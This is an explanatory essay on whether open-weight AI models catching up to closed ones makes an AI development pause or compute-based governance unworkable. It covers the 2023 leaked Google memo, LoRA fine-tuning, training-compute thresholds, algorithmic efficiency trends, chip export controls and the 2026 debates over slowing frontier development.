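# The claim that open-source catch-up makes an AI pause or compute governance unworkable

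## The leaked Google memo, pauses and compute governance

In an internal Google memo leaked in May 2023, an engineer argued that open-source language models were overtaking those of Google and OpenAI. Some readers concluded that if hobbyists can build a competitive model for a few hundred dollars, governments can no longer pause AI development or regulate it through the computing power it needs. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and others disagree, arguing that open models still trail the leading ones and that every open model derives from a large training run, which governments can control.

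A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets users reach the model only through a service. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. People often loosely call such models open source, as the memo does. A base model is the result of a full, expensive training run on a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small dataset, at a small fraction of the original cost. For instance, it can turn a base model that only continues a text into one that answers questions.

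### How the memo came out

In the Bloomberg report *‘We have no secret sauce’*, Love, Metz and Alba (2023) identified the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google. He posted it on an internal system in early April 2023, and colleagues shared it thousands of times over the next few weeks. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), explaining that an anonymous person had shared the text on a public Discord server and that the firm had verified it. This version includes a timeline that runs to 15 April, so it must be somewhat later than the one Sernau first posted.

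The word "moat" in the memo's title comes from investing. In Warren Buffett's sense, a moat is a durable advantage that keeps competitors out, such as size, patents, a high cost of entry or a strong brand (Daniel, 2023, *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*). Sernau claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had one in language models.

A Google spokesman confirmed that an employee had written the memo but said it was not an official strategy document, according to an earlier version of the Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral. Patel and Ahmad wrote that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with the memo, but they kept their reasons for a separate piece for subscribers. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, was asked about it in July 2023 on The Verge's podcast Decoder, in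 the episode *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle* (2023). He said he thought the memo was real, described it as the kind of opinion piece that Google engineers often write, and disagreed with its conclusions. He also said he had not read it in detail, and he had an obvious commercial interest in the answer, so his rejection is weak evidence against the argument. Some outsiders were impressed, including the programmer Simon Willison, who called it the most interesting piece of writing on language models he had seen in a while in *Leaked Google document* (2023).

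### Sernau's argument

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. By Sernau's timeline, somebody leaked the weights to the public on 3 March, though Love and colleagues date the leak to February. Meta had not fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, so it could not yet hold a conversation. But outsiders now had a capable base model that Meta had paid for and that was small enough to run on modest machines. Within about two weeks enthusiasts had it running on a Raspberry Pi, though too slowly to be useful, and then on a MacBook at a practical speed.

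The next development was a way to adapt the model with much less memory than ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed "low-rank adaptation", which freezes the original parameters and learns only a small correction to them. If a layer of the model is a table of numbers W₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted layer is W₀ + BA, where B has *d* rows and *r* columns, A has *r* rows and *k* columns, and the rank *r* is much smaller than *d* or *k*. This works because adapting a model to a new task seems to change it in only a few independent directions.

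LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. A square table in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 12,288 rows and columns, or about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 correction to it has 98,304. When Hu and colleagues adapted part of GPT-3 this way, the file saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Training ran only about 25% faster, and anyone using the small file still needs the full 350-gigabyte model. LoRA makes it cheaper to adapt a base model but doesn't reduce the cost of producing one.

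Sernau was most impressed that such corrections can be added together. One person can teach a model to follow instructions, a second can add dialogue, and a third can add the use of tools. The sum of many low-rank corrections need not be low-rank. A company that trains a new giant model from scratch throws away these improvements along with the original training. He concluded that a community of tinkerers could keep a model up to date without paying for a full training run.

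For evidence he listed what people had done in about six weeks:

- Stanford's Alpaca, on 13 March, added instruction-following to LLaMA. The programmer Eric Wang then showed how to do the same training with LoRA, within hours, on a single consumer graphics card.
- Vicuna, from a group of universities, followed on 19 March at a training cost of $300. Its developers used ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.
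- GPT4All, from the company Nomic, and Koala, from Berkeley, cost $100 each. When Koala's developers asked people to compare its answers with ChatGPT's, more than half the time they preferred Koala or had no preference.
- The chip company Cerebras trained a set of models from scratch on the GPT-3 design. Sernau took this to mean that the community no longer depended on LLaMA.

Vicuna's developers reported "parity" with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They had used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to grade several chatbots' answers. Willison gives the scores from the memo's chart: 68% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, 76% for Alpaca, 92% for Vicuna, 93% for Bard and 100% for ChatGPT. Sernau had added labels to the chart to show that Alpaca came two weeks after LLaMA and Vicuna one week after Alpaca. He put "parity" in quotation marks and called the grading method suspect, but he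 still relied on the trend.

This led him to his main conclusion, that small models improved quickly by many people will beat giant models improved slowly by a company. A LoRA update cost about $100 and took less than a day. He wrote that open projects were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He conceded that Google's models were still slightly better, but thought the gap was closing very fast. He cited the precedent of image generation, where the open model Stable Diffusion had quickly overshadowed OpenAI's closed DALL-E. He admitted that it was not yet clear whether language models would go the same way.

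The weakest part of Sernau's argument is its extrapolation from early gains. Fine-tuning had produced fast gains for a few weeks, starting from a base model that nobody had yet fine-tuned. His argument holds only if those gains continue until they outweigh any advantage of size, and he gave no measurements to indicate where they might stop.

Sernau was giving Google business advice. He wanted it to work with outside developers, take small models seriously, publish the weights of some of its own, and own the platform on which others build, as it does with Chrome and Android. He never mentions a pause, a law or a limit on computing power, though two passages touch on control. In one, he lists "responsible release" among the problems that open source had made moot, since entire websites already offered image models with no restrictions. In the other, he writes that the tight control Google and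 OpenAI keep over the use of their models "is a fiction", because anyone with a forbidden purpose can pick a free model instead. Both passages are about how companies release models, and whether usage rules on one product achieve much when an unrestricted substitute exists. Some readers took the memo to rule out regulation altogether, but that conclusion also requires showing that nobody can stop the next, larger model from being trained, which Sernau did not argue.

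### What a pause would halt

A pause is an agreed or imposed halt to training models beyond a stated level. The proposal in circulation when the memo leaked was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March 2023 that drew more than 31,000 signatures. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the halt to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors checking compliance.

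The signatories said explicitly that they did not want to halt AI development in general. They asked labs to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and every project on Sernau's timeline was below that level. He compared those projects with ChatGPT and Bard, and none outperformed ChatGPT. A lab that complied with the letter could have kept fine-tuning LLaMA for the whole six months.

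The letter gives no way to measure whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4", which a regulator would need before the training run. It does call for new authorities to track "large pools of computational capability", and for systems to trace leaked models. So even this short pause relied on some way of monitoring computing power. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further with a statement, which has about 134,000 signatures, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

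### Why regulators look to chips

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centres that supply compute, using reporting duties, licences, caps or export controls. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for it. The technical inputs to AI are data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so people can copy them very easily. They can copy a trained model just as easily, as the LLaMA leak had shown. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make them easier to govern.

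- *Detectability.* A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, which is hard to hide.
- *Excludability.* A government or a supplier can withhold chips from a particular buyer.
- *Quantifiability.* Inspectors can count chips and measure how fast they calculate.
- *A concentrated supply chain.* A handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication requires. At some steps there is only one.

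The case for compute governance depends on compute being important to AI performance. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues' summary of the same research, reports that the compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and that performance on the training objective improves predictably as developers add more. It also tells readers to be suspicious, because several of the full paper's authors worked at OpenAI, which has its own interest in how governments regulate its field. Some of the tools it discusses are still ideas. For example, chips that can connect at high speed with only a small number of others, which would make large training runs harder, did not exist when it was written.

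The simplest tool is a training-compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. It is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and Heim and colleagues give 10²⁶ as an example. Only a large project would reach this threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 25,000 such chips would take just under four months, while a single chip would need almost 8,000 years. A developer can calculate this before the run starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which discusses a US executive order and the EU's AI Act, therefore treats the threshold as an initial filter that picks out the few models that deserve a closer look. Other methods have to establish whether those models are dangerous.

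This kind of filter misses some capable models. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, surpassed human experts with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Heim and colleagues point out that a threshold low enough to catch a dangerous specialist model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. They expect any fixed number to go out of date fairly quickly, and want regular reviews. They also advise governments to exempt small-scale computing, mainly to protect privacy and limit the regulatory burden. Such rules would apply to the companies that train the largest base models, including any that plan to give the weights away, but not to the laptops and $100 budgets in Sernau's memo.

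## The case that open models defeat a pause and compute controls

Within a day of the memo's publication, readers had applied Sernau's business advice to regulation. On 5 May 2023 Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called the talk of guardrails and moratoria "academic". He had reason to welcome that conclusion, because he opposed a moratorium whether or not governments could enforce one. In a 2023 discussion published by the Rotman School of Management, he called the pause letter "a piece of hysteria" and said that AI was moving too slowly, since nobody wants to wait extra years for a cancer cure.

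*We have no moat*, published the same day on the progressive American news site Daily Kos, went further. It argued that AI had reached a stage where "no one can possibly hit the brakes", and that the pause letter was futile. The letter addressed "AI labs", but those were now "anyone, anywhere", because all a newcomer needed was an idea and some knowledge of coding. The writer found this alarming. The United States was averaging a mass shooting a day in 2023, while nobody had used a nuclear weapon in anger since 1945. One big reason, in the writer's view, was that far more people are able to carry out a shooting than a nuclear attack. The article also claimed that versions of LLaMA already matched the tools of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, which is more than Sernau had claimed.

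The security specialist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Jim Waldo made a more careful argument in Slate on 30 May. In *Big Tech Isn’t Prepared for A.I.’s Next Chapter* (Schneier and Waldo, 2023), they contended that governments could no longer dictate what AI research people do, because too many researchers in too many countries were doing it. They drew on the history of open-source software, where often no organisation has a duty to fix a flaw found in an obscure component on which the internet depends. Schneier and Waldo expected open models to leave nobody to hold responsible for misuse, and doubted that a community spread across many countries would respect any one country's laws. Governments could still offer incentives, such as prizes and hackathons, and regulate how people use AI, though such rules would bind only those who pay attention to the law. In their view, it was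 already too late for the large companies to withdraw their models from the open-source community.

Schneier and Waldo's evidence is mostly about adapting existing models. Anyone with a mid-priced laptop could do this in a few hours, which makes it very hard to control how many people modify models. But they also note that most of the open models of that spring were built on Meta's LLaMA. Many researchers were adapting LLaMA, and far fewer could have produced the next model like it.

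Some people who feared rapid AI progress drew the opposite lesson from the memo. They thought they had focused too much on the big companies, and wanted regulators to turn to open developers, perhaps by making them liable when others misuse their models. Sceptics replied that the whole software industry would fight such a law, that American law protects code as speech, and that suing anonymous hobbyists with no assets achieves little. Some people who trained image models had already set up shell companies to hide their identities and protect themselves from artists' lawsuits. Anonymity and a lack of assets are good reasons not to sue hobbyists, but they are poor reasons not to sue institutions such as Meta, Stanford, Berkeley, Cerebras and Nomic, which did much of the work in Sernau's timeline and which courts can easily find.

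### The premises

Put together, these writers' argument goes roughly like this:

1. Open-weight models come close to the best closed models at a small fraction of the cost.
2. The people who make them are too many and too scattered for governments to regulate.
3. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.
4. So restraining a few laboratories does not stop the capability.

Opponents of open release accept that nobody can recall released weights. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argues that developers who release weights can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open weights see the same fact as a strength, because no single company can then decide who uses a model. But the fact that released weights can't be recalled doesn't mean that governments can't stop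 the next training run.

The evidence that open models come close to proprietary ones is much better than it was in 2023, when it rested largely on one chatbot's grading of other chatbots. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. (In agentic tasks, a model works through many steps on its own.) By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that caused a stir in January 2025, for economically valuable work.

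This improvement weakens another part of the argument. The tinkerers in 2023 were numerous and scattered, but they were only fine-tuning small models. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 come from Chinese AI companies, which are few enough for the Chinese government to regulate. The obstacle for an American regulator is now less the number of developers than its lack of jurisdiction over them.

### Leading or following

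The claim "does not stop the capability" has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, open developers advance on their own and will overtake the closed laboratories whether or not those laboratories pause. In the weak version, open developers follow the closed laboratories after a lag.

Sernau held the strong version, at least as a forecast. In a passage that Willison quotes, he wrote that open alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI's models unless the company changed its stance. The Daily Kos writer also held it, expecting that the next breakthrough would probably arrive without a press release. Schneier and Waldo are closer to the weak version. They write that open source "isn't very good at original innovations" but can be overwhelming once it picks one up. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models and campaigns for them, is also closer to the weak version.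 In his *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026), he describes one of his essays as explaining why open models will constantly be behind closed ones in performance.

If the strong version of the claim is true, a pause among the leading companies would only change who leads. Progress would continue among people whom no regulator is watching, and a training-compute threshold would miss them because they don't need large runs. To stop them, a government would have to police ordinary computers, which hardly anyone proposes.

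The weak version implies only that a pause would not keep existing capabilities out of circulation. Suppose the leading laboratories stop at some level for six months, and open models trail by about four months, the average gap reported in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). By the fourth month, anyone can download a model at the level where the leaders stopped, and can use it without any safeguards that closed developers put on their own services. But the pause has still served its purpose, because nobody has gone beyond that level.

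Even so, the weak version makes a pause harder to sustain. The leading laboratories sell access to models that are better than the free ones, and a pause longer than the lag removes that advantage. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear, already common in August 2026, that open models will stay good enough at a much lower price and turn AI models into a commodity, with disastrous effects on the laboratories' margins. In July, Dean Ball of OpenAI worried publicly that AI might become a "public good" instead of a market product. *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* (Bedor, 2026) quotes his post in order to mock it. A company with that worry has a strong incentive to refuse a pause or leave one early.

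A third possibility, between the two versions, is that open developers would keep advancing after the leaders stop, but more slowly because they would have nobody to copy. A pause would then slow progress rather than stop it. Measurements of the lag can't show by how much, because they come from years when the leading companies kept advancing.

### Thresholds that erode

The best argument added since 2023 is that a training-compute threshold fixed today will catch fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to catch. Algorithmic efficiency improves every year, so developers need less compute to reach a given performance. This argument holds even if open developers aren't ahead of anyone.

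Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, puts the fall in the compute needed for a given capability at roughly threefold a year, a figure from 2024 research by Ho and colleagues. If a model takes C₀ operations to train today, a model of equal performance takes C₀ / 3ᵗ operations after *t* years. A tenfold fall takes log 10 / log 3 years, or about 2.1. For a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, the numbers work out as follows, using the same chip speed as in the earlier example:

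| Years from now | Compute for the same performance | Training time on eight chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | about 1,000 years |
| 2.1 | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 100 years |
| 4.2 | 10²⁴ FLOP | about 10 years |
| 6.3 | 10²³ FLOP | about 1 year |

Chips also improve. Barnett reports that the computing performance a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of a given capability almost fourfold a year, or tenfold in about 1.7 years.

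A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold tenfold about every two years. Each cut extends the rules to more people, first to smaller companies and university groups, and eventually to anyone who owns a single server. If the trend holds long enough, training that once needed a large data centre will fall within the exemption Heim and colleagues wanted for small-scale computing.

These figures depend heavily on the rate. A tenfold fall in the compute needed takes 3.3 years if the requirement halves each year, and 1.4 years if it falls fivefold each year. By this calculation, a fixed threshold restricts a given capability only for a limited time, until reaching it takes little compute. The threshold may still be useful in the meantime, since the largest developers benefit from better algorithms first.

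Controls on compute might slow this erosion, because researchers need compute to find and test better algorithms. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, tried to measure this effect. He catalogued 36 innovations in pre-training (the expensive stage that produces a base model) used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have stayed within various compute caps.

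Many of the 36 innovations needed very little computation. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is 2.5 million times higher. The paper trained every model on one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100, the Nvidia chip Barnett uses as his yardstick. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and needed only brief tests. Some of those tests still needed a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, a method for splitting a training run across many chips, used machines equal to about 50 H100s.

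About half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett studied would still have been possible under a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half would also have been possible if each researcher had been limited to eight H100s. Both caps are far stricter than anything proposed in the pause letter. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

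This is good evidence that a 10²⁶ threshold would not affect most algorithmic research, but it doesn't show how much progress would continue under a strict cap. Barnett counts innovations without weighting them by importance, and the half that a cap would have blocked may have contributed more than the other half. Published papers also leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing of whether a method still works at scale, so the innovations took more compute than the papers report. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly, run smaller tests and look for ideas that take little compute to try.

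The compute that research needs is also growing. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take around 10²⁴ operations. A cap at that level, well below the compute used for the largest models of 2025, might then start to constrain research. Barnett warns that his results don't prove algorithmic progress is unmanageable, and he thinks caps need to be combined with other measures, such as legal frameworks.

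### The claim in 2026

The claim resurfaced when the leading laboratories began to discuss slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of their employees signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the people building AI increasingly agreed that a slowdown might be necessary, but that no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone. An enforceable agreement is the usual solution to a prisoner's dilemma, but it works only if everyone who matters joins.

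Kimi K3 had just made that proviso look doubtful. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) called its performance frontier-level, and its weights were free to download. So when Amodei proposed in September that frontier developers slow down to let oversight catch up, some commentators objected that any such pact would leave out open-source developers. Their objection extends a point Anthropic had already conceded. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doubted that Amodei's measures would address the danger and cited Anthropic's statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. If so, a pause by all the closed laboratories could have the same result, as long as a developer outside the agreement is close behind and able to continue alone.

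Prominent advocates of open models tend to make a narrower argument. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, warn that if the United States restricts open models at home, much of the world will adopt China's. They accept that open models which may reach frontier capabilities are worth monitoring for security. They argue that a ban would backfire, not that governments have no power over open models. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and declined it, according to Mozilla. The legal scholars Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, writing with Meyers (2026) in *Where the Weight Lies*, still treat it as an open question whether anyone could implement such a ban.

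Amodei also thinks a full pause is infeasible, but his reason is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has a similar worry about China but supports a pause. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

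## The case that pauses and compute controls would still work

Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, answered Sernau's memo about a week after it leaked. He thought Sernau had the facts wrong, but agreed that if open developers were overtaking Google, governments were in serious trouble. He saw large training runs and the lead of a few laboratories as the last points of control over AI, and if the memo was right, both were disappearing. In that case, he could think of little anyone could do short of shutting down the internet.

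### The reply to the memo

Mowshowitz complained that Sernau had assumed his conclusion. The open projects came close to Google's chatbot because Meta had provided a base model that wasn't far behind Google's. Once outsiders had LLaMA, they made decent copies of existing products and got them running on cheap hardware, and Mowshowitz thought they were better at this than Meta. But this didn't show that they could produce the next base model. They also couldn't keep their best technique, LoRA, to themselves. It came from researchers at Microsoft, and Google was free to use it.

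He was also unimpressed by the chart that put Vicuna at 92% and Bard at 93%. Bard was weak at the time, so a test on which it scored 93% must have been easy, and easy tests hide differences between models. He expected the open models to do relatively worse on harder tasks, and some people who ran them at home that month reported the same thing. Vicuna held up well in short conversations, but one user found that no local model could stay coherent over a whole module of Python code. One model tried to close code blocks with curly braces, which Python doesn't use for that. These are anecdotes, and the user admitted that the settings might have been wrong.

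Sernau had asked who would pay for a slightly better model with restrictions when a free one had none. Mowshowitz said that he would, and that he would only think about cancelling his $20-a-month OpenAI subscription when a free model came very close to GPT-4 and had the same features. He also rejected Sernau's precedent from image generation. Sernau had compared Stable Diffusion with DALL-E, but Mowshowitz compared it with Midjourney, another closed image generator, and found Stable Diffusion far behind. This matters for regulation because, if customers keep paying for the better model, the leading companies can keep funding larger training runs and maintain their lead.

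The forecaster Peter Wildeford was harsher, and called the memo about 90% nonsense, possibly 95%. He reasoned that if Google and OpenAI had no moat, they must have been very incompetent in spending more than a billion dollars on talent and compute. This argument is weak on its own, since large companies do sometimes waste a billion dollars. A reader in one online discussion made a better argument, that open developers might well be good at getting more out of small models, but the capabilities that could cause a catastrophe probably depend much more on the quality of the base model. If so, the cheap improvements on Sernau's timeline revealed little about the danger regulators most wanted to prevent.

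### What the $300 leaves out

Some arithmetic shows how much the open projects owed to Meta. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Two of these run the token through the model, and four work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (65 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

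This run took roughly a million chip-hours, or three weeks on about 2,000 Nvidia A100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 per chip-hour, it cost about $1.5 million, 5,000 times Vicuna's $300.

That comparison is a little unfair, because Vicuna's developers used the 13-billion-parameter version. Meta trained it on about 1 trillion tokens, which took a seventh as much compute. At the same price for compute, the training cost around $200,000, still about 700 times as much as the fine-tuning. Neither figure includes staff, data or failed experiments.

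The tinkerers depended on somebody else's large training run, as Mowshowitz said, but that run was small by the standards of the proposed controls. The biggest LLaMA used less than a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that Heim and colleagues give as an example of a threshold. The pause letter asked laboratories to stop at GPT-4's level, and GPT-4 took nearly forty times as much compute as LLaMA, by outside estimates. A regulator enforcing either rule would have let Meta train LLaMA. To keep LLaMA from the tinkerers, the regulator would have needed a threshold near 10²³ FLOP, which would also catch many harmless projects, or a separate rule about releasing weights.

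Because the next advance at the frontier depends on large training runs, governments have a way to control it. They have much less control over open models a step or two behind, and will have even less as better algorithms reduce the compute those models need.

### Why the largest spenders get there first

Controlling the frontier may still be worth a lot, if dangerous capabilities appear there first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why they probably would. In their model, a developer invests *i* dollars, which buys *b* = f_h(*i*) operations at current hardware prices. Those operations produce a model with performance *p* = f_a(*b*), where f_a represents the algorithms of the day. Putting the two together gives

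*p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)).

As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect, so the people with the largest budgets move on to something new while everyone else catches up with what they had before.

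A simplified version of the model shows how long catching up takes. Suppose performance depends only on spending multiplied by efficiency, and efficiency grows by a factor *g* every year. If the leader outspends a follower by a factor *R*, the follower reaches each level log *R* / log *g* years after the leader. Using the rates Barnett reports, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and 1.3-fold from hardware, *g* is about 3.9:

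| Leader outspends follower by | Follower's delay |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.7 years |
| 100 times | 3.4 years |
| 1,000 times | 5.1 years |

The delay stays the same as long as the spending ratio does. Pilz and colleagues think the delay is more likely to grow, because the largest developers have historically increased their spending faster than others and may keep their best algorithms secret.

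Governments could use the delay to prepare. Pilz and colleagues want them to make large developers test new models for dangerous capabilities and share the results, so that others can build defences before those capabilities spread. For example, a leading model could find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biotechnology, where attackers may have so large an advantage that even a better model wouldn't help defenders much. They think governments may have to restrict the spread of capabilities in such cases.

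The model assumes that compute is the main determinant of performance, and that developers have enough data and equal access to better algorithms. It also works less well where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget barely improves accuracy and latecomers catch up. Performance here means a direct measure, such as how well a language model predicts text. Practical abilities can appear abruptly as that measure improves, so developers may not foresee a dangerous one.

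For open-weight models, the biggest limitation is that publishing the weights removes the delay altogether. Imitating a closed model also shortens the delay. In the simplified version above, the four-month average gap that Mozilla reports would mean that the leaders spend only about 1.6 times as much as open developers. If the real ratio is larger, open developers must be catching up by some means other than spending.

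Heim, a leading advocate of compute governance, and his co-authors make the fairly modest claim that overseeing the largest developers helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". Advocates don't promise that compute governance will keep a capability scarce forever, so anyone who calls it unworkable because it can't is rejecting a claim they don't make.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much a cap on training compute would slow progress. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010, or fourfold a year. With a threefold annual gain from better algorithms, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A cap at the current maximum would leave only the threefold gain, so an advance that would otherwise take one year would take about 2.3 years. Progress would be slower still if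 researchers needed large experiments to improve their algorithms. On these figures, a fixed cap would slow progress substantially, but regulators would have to keep lowering it to achieve a complete pause.

### Chips, distillation and testing

By 2026 it was much harder to argue that open models were far behind, and defenders of compute controls relied more on China's chip shortage. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Some US officials were reportedly considering at the time whether to bar American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that a ban would address neither of his two main worries.

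The first worry is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has and uses it to dominate other countries or repress its own people. It could do this with a model it never releases, so a rule about open weights wouldn't help. The second is that someone uses a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack. Amodei thinks open-weight models may be riskier for such attacks, but the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and the ban would bind only those businesses.

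He proposed three other measures. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release.

The argument for chip controls extends Mowshowitz's argument about large training runs. Amodei argues that China makes few advanced chips, and so can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that American production in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, 43 to 111 times the 62,000 to 160,000 estimated for the Chinese company Huawei. That ratio overstates the difference in what developers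 can use, because Chinese companies can also buy smuggled chips or rent computing power abroad. But Feith adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as their major constraint.

Amodei acknowledges that distillation is the weak point in these controls. It takes much less compute than training from scratch, and he thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it. This concedes a lot to people who say that open models are catching up, but it also implies that Chinese developers would have much less to copy if the leading developers paused.

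Testing addresses the risk from open-weight models most directly, but it needs the most cooperation. Amodei says it would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to agree. He thinks it might, at least for biological weapons, which threaten China too. He also hopes that new training methods could make open-weight models safer, and wants tests to determine how risky these models are. Mowshowitz doesn't share this hope, and headed a section of his newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This".

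### How far the leaders could slow down

In September Amodei went further, calling for the whole industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense. The models of that time couldn't deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so laboratories would have learned little from them about how to control more dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

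His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators nearly as much access as employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Chinese developers, including the makers of the strongest open-weight models, are involved only in the third step.

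Until then, the plan depends on the size of the American lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, so a six-month lead would allow a six-month delay. In Amodei's plan, export controls hold China back and, by lengthening the lead, give American laboratories more time to work on safety.

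This is a coherent answer to the objection that a pause only hands the lead to someone else, but if the lead is only months, it allows a far shorter slowdown than the many years Lifland thinks necessary. Bauschard doubts that the lead matters as much as Amodei assumes, since a country can be ahead in models and behind in factories, energy or robotics. He also warns that a very large American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and provoke the conflict the lead was supposed to prevent.

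Export controls could also make the third step harder. The Chinese commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). One Chinese commentator complained that Amodei was trying to widen the American lead while admitting he would eventually need China's cooperation. The two aims conflict to some extent, but a country short of chips may also have more reason to accept a deal.

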